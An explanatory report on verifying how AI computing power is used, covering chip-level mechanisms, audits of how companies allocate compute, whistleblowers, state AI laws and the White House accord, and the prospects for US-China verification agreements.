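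New designs would also take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment. If chip companies had started in December 2026, the chips would be widely enough deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

In the meantime, verifiers could add equipment to existing machines, such as network taps. Petrie and colleagues suggest a custom network card that would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected at first by locks, seals and cameras. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes another approach, designed for privacy-preserving training on older chips. A trusted CPU component keeps the model, sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted AI chip and recomputes a random part of the results. This can catch false results in a declared job, but the AI chip could still do other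 work between requests.

### Who could switch the chips off?

A mechanism that can block forbidden training could also block a hospital's software or a rival's whole AI industry. Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new cryptographic licence. Whoever signs the licences would have great power over the chips' owners. Ansari regards this as a mainly political objection that many states would find decisive.

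Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling computing could be badly abused. They propose requiring several major states to approve every rule, so that none could use the system for its own ends. The circuit that destroys a chip after tampering would have no remote trigger. But chips that need regular signed updates to keep running would stop if the states could no longer agree to sign them.

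They also offer a version that verifies without blocking anything. It would remove the danger of a remote shutdown, but chips in a secret warehouse would run normally, so it would also remove the main advantage against hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a few of the operator's own chips grant the licences while the verifier watches their communications. The verifier could not shut anything down, but it could see hidden chips' licence requests. The operator would need well-guarded spare licensing chips, because an enemy that sabotaged the ones in use could stop all the other chips.

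Slowing a chip down may not be enough to enforce a treaty. Ansari describes a design in which a chip without a licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, the imagined site would still have the computing power of 1,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in about a month.

### Products and pilots in late 2026

Confidential computing has improved quickly. Gu and colleagues could use it with only one H100 at a time, although their server held eight. It now covers groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and encrypts the links between them. The newer Vera Rubin system extends it to a full rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. That system is already in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. A site with 100,000 AI chips would need about 1,400 such racks, and a verifier would have to connect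 the reports from every rack working on the same job.

Products that certify the work itself are much further behind. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered customers as of September and found that none sold a certificate linking each output to the input, model and protected hardware that produced it. Ansari placed such certificates among technologies roughly five to ten years away. Running a model inside attested hardware was placed two to three years away, because the parts exist and companies mostly need to build them into their services. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but these signatures let their own systems recognise it later and don't prove to an outsider which model ran.

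The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the use of confidential computing for AI safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Such an evaluation can protect both the company's model and the evaluator's questions, but it covers only the model the company submits, not what the company's other chips are doing.

FlexHEGs are still at the research stage. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally in 2025. Together that is at most $14.1 million, which would buy fewer than 500 H100s.

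## Can an audit show what the computing was for?

Suppose the chips at the 100,000-chip site could certify their work perfectly, so that a verifier knew which model had run and could read every prompt and answer. One prompt asks how to make a training program use less memory. It might have come from a customer building a small model, a safety tester measuring how good the model is at AI research, or an engineer who wanted the answer for the training run that will produce the model's successor. Re-execution would give a match in all three cases, so the verifier could not use it to tell them apart.

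To tell these cases apart, a verifier has to find out who sent the prompt and what happened to the answer. The chip has no record of either, but the company's account database, job scheduler and payment records might, so checking purpose is more like a financial audit than an inspection of machines.

### Keeping accounts of computing

On 10 November 2026, Lifland described an audit of this kind, called "verified compute allocation disclosures". An AI company would regularly report how it divides its computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland would like companies to publish the shares, but considers the checked record the essential part.

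The research share matters to Lifland because a rule that only delayed training runs would let a company keep developing better methods in the meantime. The company could apply them all at once when it got approval for a run, and a rival might steal them before then.

A week later, Larsen and Dean published a method for producing the figures. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. The rest of the entry would depend on the kind of work.

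| Kind of work | Who is named | What else the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account | Model, number of tokens, usually the text, and whether any of it feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The access key used | The same, plus links to any AI research jobs it launched |
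| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, usually the text, and a link to the work it monitors |

The links are there because an AI agent can start jobs by itself. An employee might ask a coding agent to try ten changes to a training program. The agent's reasoning counts as internal use of a model, and each experiment is a separate research job. The links would let an auditor who picked one of the experiments trace it back to the agent and then to the employee. Without them, the agent's reasoning could pass for ordinary office use.

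The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training runs, experiments on algorithms, preparing data, and running existing models to help with any of these. Finally, the company would estimate how much of its computing was idle, for example because chips were spares or were in racks not yet in use.

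A company with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. Larsen and Dean's illustrative result would divide them as follows.

| Use | Share | Chip-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 21.5 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 million |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% | 0.7 million |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 1.3 million |
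| Other research and development | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 million |

The share for serving customers is not far from Anthropic's real figure of at most 27%. The 2% has its own row because this work both serves a customer and improves the company's own models. Counting it as capabilities work would raise the capabilities total to 66%.

The company might publish these shares every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects not classed as capabilities work, picked at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the computing used by such projects were really for capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. But readers would have to recognise that project from a description the company wrote.

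### How far to trust the shares

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its shares voluntarily has little to gain by misstating them, but a company under a cap could do more research by misstating them.

The figures can be wrong without anyone deciding to lie. If a cap threatens a team's project, the team has a reason to describe it as safety work, and many small choices like this could together distort the figures. Larsen and Dean also consider deception by executives and conspiracies among staff that the leadership doesn't know about. They want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports or under a dedicated regulation. A chief executive and board who could be held liable would probably want to check the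 figures themselves.

Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even when companies are under strong pressure to misreport. They base this estimate on their analysis of how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond. It is a forecast for a proposed audit, so it deserves less confidence than an error rate measured by planting false entries in a real company's logs.

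If the 6% refers to all of a company's computing, a company that reported meeting Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on capabilities research might be using 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, but still far below the 64% in their example. An audit this accurate could show that a company had cut its research substantially. It could not rule out a secret training run, since even 5% of the imagined site's computing could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days using 8-bit numbers.

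In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya expects that rival states would need to verify more than totals such as the split between training and inference. A total can be nearly right even when the small part that is wrong contains the forbidden work.

### Labels that are hard to check

Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research and that there are many borderline cases. For example, training a model to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong makes it safer, because it misleads fewer people, and also more useful. Under their rule, this is capabilities work. The rule stops companies from getting around the cap simply by calling their work safety research, but it also counts some valuable safety research against the cap, which may discourage companies from doing it.

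The rule is harder to apply when the benefits appear later. An auditor might approve a study of how a model stores facts as safety research, and a year later the study might lead to a cheaper training method. Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters less than ensuring that nobody can use the other category for work that greatly advances capabilities. The auditor would then have to judge how much a project might advance capabilities, and would probably need to be an AI researcher to do so.

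Auditors may be unable to read confidential customer traffic, because some customers have "zero data retention", which means the AI company doesn't store their prompts and answers. The log would still contain the account, the model, the number of tokens and the chip time. But an auditor could not read the text for signs of AI research, or re-run the prompts to check that the declared model had answered them. If a third of the customer traffic in the example had this protection, auditors would have no text to read for about 6% of what the company's chips did.

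A company might exploit this by running its own research through a friendly firm's account. The company could have software label each conversation before deleting the text, but the auditor would have to trust the labels because nobody could compare them with the text. Larsen and Dean's log also allows for internal traffic without stored text, and an auditor might reasonably ask why a company needs that.

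Companies can also do research on computers that aren't theirs. Lifland points out that a company could use a competitor's publicly available model for its own AI research. The competitor would log the work as serving a customer, and the company doing the research would have no chip-hours to log. Both disclosures could be accurate, but the work would not appear as capabilities research in either.

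Payments to the competitor might reveal the arrangement. If both companies took part in the auditing scheme, auditors could compare the seller's customer accounts with the buyer's spending. But if the buyer used an intermediary, neither company's records would name the other. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies state in their disclosures that they are not using outside computing in this way or mislabelling capabilities work. This would not help an auditor find a violation, but if someone else found one, it would show that the company had made a false statement.

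### Letting an auditor in

An auditor with access to the whole log could see the code and data behind every experiment, so a company would want to control who reads it and what they can tell others. AI companies are already negotiating over this with outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that evaluators should have editorial independence. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over whole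 reports but does redact confidential information.

The companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to a rival. One person told Reuters that the talks covered having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working at two AI companies at once. Another said that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

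A compute audit might be easier to publish, because its main result is a handful of percentages. But the evidence behind those percentages is more sensitive than most model tests, and outsiders who saw only the percentages would have to trust the auditor's honesty and competence. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, sees money as a further problem, because nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators.

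### Employees, interviews and intelligence

The engineer who ran an experiment usually knows what it was for, regardless of what the log records. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three could help with each of the four checks, including the search for hidden clusters, for which a company's log is useless.

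Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and have many precedents. Baker and colleagues consider narrow schemes in which employees report possible violations privately. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how much the number of people who know about a violation matters. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, and they all decide independently. If 300 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 95%. If only ten know, it is just under 10%. Real accomplices would not be independent, since a manager would pick those least likely to talk, and one punishment could frighten all of them. AI agents may also reduce the number of people involved, since fewer employees need to know what the experiments are for if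 agents run most of them.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this kind of evidence can be. CNBC reported that the company dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could discourage reports whatever the reason for them.

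Interviews let a verifier ask directly what the computing was for. Inspectors could question several members of a team separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts of a project. The method fails if the staff can lie without getting caught. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that it could be abused.

Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's agreement to recruit informants, intercept communications or break into computers, so they are more useful against a state that refuses inspections. Their findings are harder to use in public, because third parties can't easily check them and a government may not want to reveal its sources. Spying is also more adversarial than an agreed inspection and may make the other side less willing to cooperate.

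Baker and colleagues think that methods based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, whereas operators will probably be able to get round the technical methods until research progresses substantially. A tip could also make an audit more efficient, because an auditor who knew which project to examine would not have to rely on it turning up in a random sample.

### What the White House accord and the state laws require

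President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document is voluntary and lists four layers of oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

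The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an essay in Homeland Security Newswire, compares the accord with agreements between companies and the US government's committee on foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The essay's writer, who used to negotiate them, objects that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls.

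On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls should be in place, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance. An auditor could do all the work this timetable requires of it without learning how much of a company's computing goes to research.

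Three states have passed binding laws for the largest developers.

| | Status in December 2026 | Independent audit | Role of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes, of model safety | None |
| California | In force | Not required | Decides which models the law covers |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required | Decides which models the law covers |
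| Illinois | Registration from 2027, audits from 2028 | Yearly, of compliance with the safety rules | Decides which models the law covers |

None of them requires anyone to verify what a company's chips were used for.

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which the whole imagined site could perform in about 17 days using 8-bit numbers. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this total includes reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model. But a developer must hire an auditor only once it qualifies as large, so a developer that undercounted its FLOP might never have an auditor who could notice.

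California and New York came close to the Illinois approach without adopting it. New York's bill originally required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A separate California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of independent organisations to assess AI models. Senator McNerney's office announced that it takes effect on 1 January. Another new California law sets up a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

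The Illinois act also addresses some of the problems a compute audit would face. Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company can require them to read documents on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The company pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

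The act's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A data-centre technician who noticed an undeclared training run would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Even a covered employee is protected only with reason to believe that the company has broken the act or is creating a catastrophic risk, and exceeding a voluntary cap on research may do neither.

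A company could choose to bring its compute disclosures under these laws. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about their compliance with it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company promised accurate compute disclosures in its framework, as Larsen and Dean suggest, a deliberately false disclosure could be illegal. Illinois has the same prohibition, and auditors there will have to check whether companies comply with their frameworks, which on a plain reading would include the promise about compute.

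The incentive would be weak. In Illinois the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, about the price of 33 H100s, and $3 million for each later one. A company could also remove the promise from its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York's law also allows the state's regulator to consider additional reporting requirements. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that would require confidential reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. They found that companies don't have to disclose most information about how far they have automated AI research. They want companies to share more of it voluntarily, but would limit mandatory publication to information about managing risks, such as safety practices and incidents.

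## Could rival states accept such checks?

A company that lets an auditor read its logs risks a leak to a competitor, but a state that opens its data centres to a rival's inspectors may also reveal how its armed forces and spies use AI. Suppose the imagined 100,000-chip site runs a chatbot in one hall and analyses satellite photographs for an intelligence agency in the next. Inspectors trying to rule out secret training would have to check both halls, and the operator's government has good reason to keep them out of the second.

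### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar conflict in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

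An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence and foreign policy, draws a lesson for AI from this episode. Each inspection would have provided some assurance and also an opportunity to spy. Each government's number was a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not a technical finding.

The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could likewise limit large data centres, which satellites can see, and leave out what the chips inside them compute.

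### How a better check can make agreement harder

The article's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Neither side would have to stop training, but each would warn the other so that neither had to fear a sudden leap by its rival. A jointly run office would receive records of chip use, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for access if something looked wrong.

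The central claim is that improving one part of such a system can worsen another. Suppose the office can't tell whether a training run stayed below the threshold, so it asks how many chips took part, how the operator connected them, and what traffic passed between them. The answers help to settle this, but they also show how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The country therefore insists on vaguer reports, which leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand stricter checks.

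AI adds to the problem because software that is better at finding violations is also better at drawing conclusions from seemingly harmless reports. A series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. A rival can also keep the reports, so a government has to consider what the rival could infer from them years later with better software.

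More efficient training methods could also undermine the threshold, because a run that stays within the agreed amount of computation may then produce a much more capable model than the negotiators expected.

This conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work the article draws on, compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold unrelated commercial secrets. AI data centres are as visible as silos, but, as with fermenters, it is hard to tell what they are being used for.

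The argument gives good reason to think that checks which reveal less also provide less assurance, but little indication of how much less. Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements suggest that the loss can sometimes be small, since much slower probes, which reveal less about a model, were almost as accurate as fast ones. If other checks behave like this one, states could collect much less detail with only a small loss of assurance.

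A treaty would need what War on the Rocks calls "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Nobody knows yet whether AI chip monitoring can do this against a hostile government.

### Equipment that both sides can inspect

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, despite their pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover.

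Harack and colleagues propose two main designs. The first puts new devices in a data centre's network equipment to hash all the traffic. Such devices can be much simpler than AI chips, so older chip factories could make them, perhaps with both sides taking part in production. The researchers think focused work could produce and deploy these devices in as little as several months. The second design gets the hashes from confidential computing features already in some AI chips.

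Both designs also need a neutral data centre that the two states build, guard and inspect together. It would do the job of the small trusted clusters used for re-execution. It would keep the operator's data secret, and would also keep the verifier's tests secret so that the operator couldn't prepare for them.

Some of their other suggestions concern military computing. States could keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that an inspector checking the chips would see little else. Researchers could investigate whether inspectors can monitor data centres built into containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places. States could also agree to verify an activity only later, when information about it was less sensitive.

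But a delay would make the check less useful as a warning. The imagined site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days using 8-bit numbers. If the records reached the verifier after 90 days, the run would have been over for more than ten weeks.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verifiability to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". The five-year estimate seems more useful for planning than the estimate of several months, because they acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of installing the network devices at scale. The neutral data centre would be an extraordinary target for spies, since copies of both countries' best models might pass through it.

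### Would the checks fail separately?

Baker and colleagues put more weight on having several kinds of evidence. Three of their six "largely independent" layers rely on people. The other three are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose there are three checks and each misses 30% of violations. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

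0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

If they always fail together, the second and third checks add nothing and the share stays at 30%.

Real checks would probably fall somewhere between. Imagine that one shared weakness defeats every check in 10% of cases. For each check to miss 30% overall, it must miss about 22% of the remaining cases, and with n checks the share missed by all of them is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222^n.

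| Number of checks | Independent | One shared weakness in 10% of cases | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 10% | 30% |

With the shared weakness, doubling the number of checks from three to six hardly helps. Finding and fixing the weakness would help much more.

Some of the six layers share weaknesses. Taps and power sensors would both depend on trusted clusters to analyse what they record, so a hidden flaw in those clusters could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on staff who are willing to talk, and a government could give the secret work only to people it trusted to stay silent. The six layers may therefore be closer to four independent ones. Even so, combining a network tap with an informant is probably better than combining two devices, because a method that defeats the tap is unlikely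 to stop the informant from talking.

### After an alarm

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of three independent checks raises a false alarm about an honest state in 5% of years. If one alarm is enough for an accusation, the honest state has a 14% chance of being accused each year. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 0.7% but raises the share of violations that escape accusation from 2.7% to 22%.

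Inspectors would also face too many alarms to follow up each one in person. The building-level power test by Kimpson, Baker and Graham raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. At that rate, a country with 100 monitored buildings would have about 55 false alarms a year. Three or even seven inspections would not be nearly enough, so the two sides would have to settle most alarms without a visit.

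They could do this in stages. Suppose the meter on a hall that the operator declared as inference shows the regular rhythm of training. One possible sequence would be:

| Step | What happens | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The operator explains the reading, for example as a large batch of questions run overnight | Very little |
| Check of records | A trusted cluster repeats a sample of that night's work | Staff time, and the disclosure of a pass or fail |
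| Visit | Inspectors trace cables and examine chips, with unrelated equipment covered | Some knowledge of the site's layout |
| Pause | The operator stops the cluster while inspectors examine it | All the cluster's work, at most about 2 trillion written tokens a day if the whole site stops |

Harack and colleagues raise a similar possibility, in which software does the routine checking and people step in only when its results are ambiguous. This would limit how often foreign inspectors saw anything sensitive.

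Each step also gives a cheating operator time. A thousand of the site's chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. If the clarification and the records check each took two weeks, a run that began on the day of the alarm would be one day from the limit when inspectors arrived. An agreement would need deadlines, and perhaps a rule that the cluster pauses automatically when the operator misses one.

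The operator might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could take a refusal as evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then not have to prove what the chips were doing. But this works only if the requests are reasonable, because otherwise a verifier could demand military secrets and treat the refusal as proof of cheating.

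No international body could force a great power to pause a computing cluster. A rival could request a pause and, if refused, threaten to stop complying itself. Because that threat is a severe response to one unusual reading of a cluster's power use, War on the Rocks recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one.

### Switching the chips off

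The simplest fallback is to switch the chips off everywhere. Inspectors would no longer have to distinguish training from inference or find out what any computation was for. They also wouldn't need to see weights, prompts or code, so most of the conflict with secrecy would disappear.

Small violations at known sites would also be easier to detect if the sites were supposed to be off. At the imagined site, 1,000 chips use about 1.45 megawatts. A verifier could easily miss that while the site is running and drawing 145 megawatts, but it would be hard to explain during a shutdown. Thermal images could give a rough check from outside, since the site's large cooling plant should then be cold.

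Undeclared clusters would remain as hard to find as before. The known chips would still exist, and once switched back on, the imagined site could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Inspectors would therefore want to lock the power switches, disconnect cables or remove parts, and leave cameras behind. Exempting military chips would bring back the problem of telling what those chips were doing.

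*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them restart. David disclaims expertise, but IFP reached much the same conclusion. Countries would lose a great deal in a shutdown, which would end customer services, medical research and safety research along with the forbidden training. A country with more chips would give up more. If better tools could prevent such losses, they might be worth developing even if governments don't want an agreement now.

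Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and doubt that governments will plan ahead. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects that an AI disaster with many deaths could instead lead President Trump to deal directly with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, but says the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped doesn't exist today. His view of the technology may be too pessimistic for known sites, because verifying a complete shutdown takes much less technology than verifying a ban on training alone, but it is fair for hidden sites.

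### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed anything close to these checks. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and urged the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down the calls for a slowdown.

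Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to start a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu says the channel's value will depend on how "incident" is defined and who answers at each end. The two states could use such a channel to ask for clarification after an alarm, but someone would first need a way to detect violations.

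The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The official Chinese account mentions no inspections or limits on computing.

The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compliance would be very hard to check from a data centre, because the same model could recommend an attack whether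 or not an officer then approved it.

Bessent also said the agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries, and that Washington was tightening its limits on chips and remote access. Trump said on 20 November that the countries could work together on safeguards for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, and repeated that whoever wins in AI wins. The Chinese economist Cui Fan thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (quoted in Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

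That advantage could make an agreement easier or harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him more room to approve talks, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification while extending its lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. But a government that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn a rival about its progress, as War on the Rocks observes. China may see checks on computing as another way to keep it behind.

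Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, expresses China's objection by asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible trade in which China would accept checks on exported chips and get more of them in return. If the United States could verify how the chips were used, it could replace some of its blanket bans with narrower limits. This offer may appeal less to China than it once did, since Bessent says Chinese buyers have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy with a licence.

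### Pilots under way

Small tests on real hardware have begun without a diplomatic agreement. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two of them. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, the method for checking a model's answers despite rounding differences. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded "red team", whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

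Lucid's arrangement is particularly valuable because much of the existing evidence comes from researchers who designed both the check and the attacks on it. Baker and colleagues call for more tests of this kind, pilot programmes at AI companies, and funding from governments and philanthropists.

Governments have funded verification research before they had an agreement that would use it. Amodo cites Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, and the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured underground explosions at each other's test sites. Their governments had left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty 25 years earlier.

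Work on verifying AI chips still has little money and few researchers. Harack and colleagues have in mind five years of serious effort, which would end in December 2031 if it began in January 2027.
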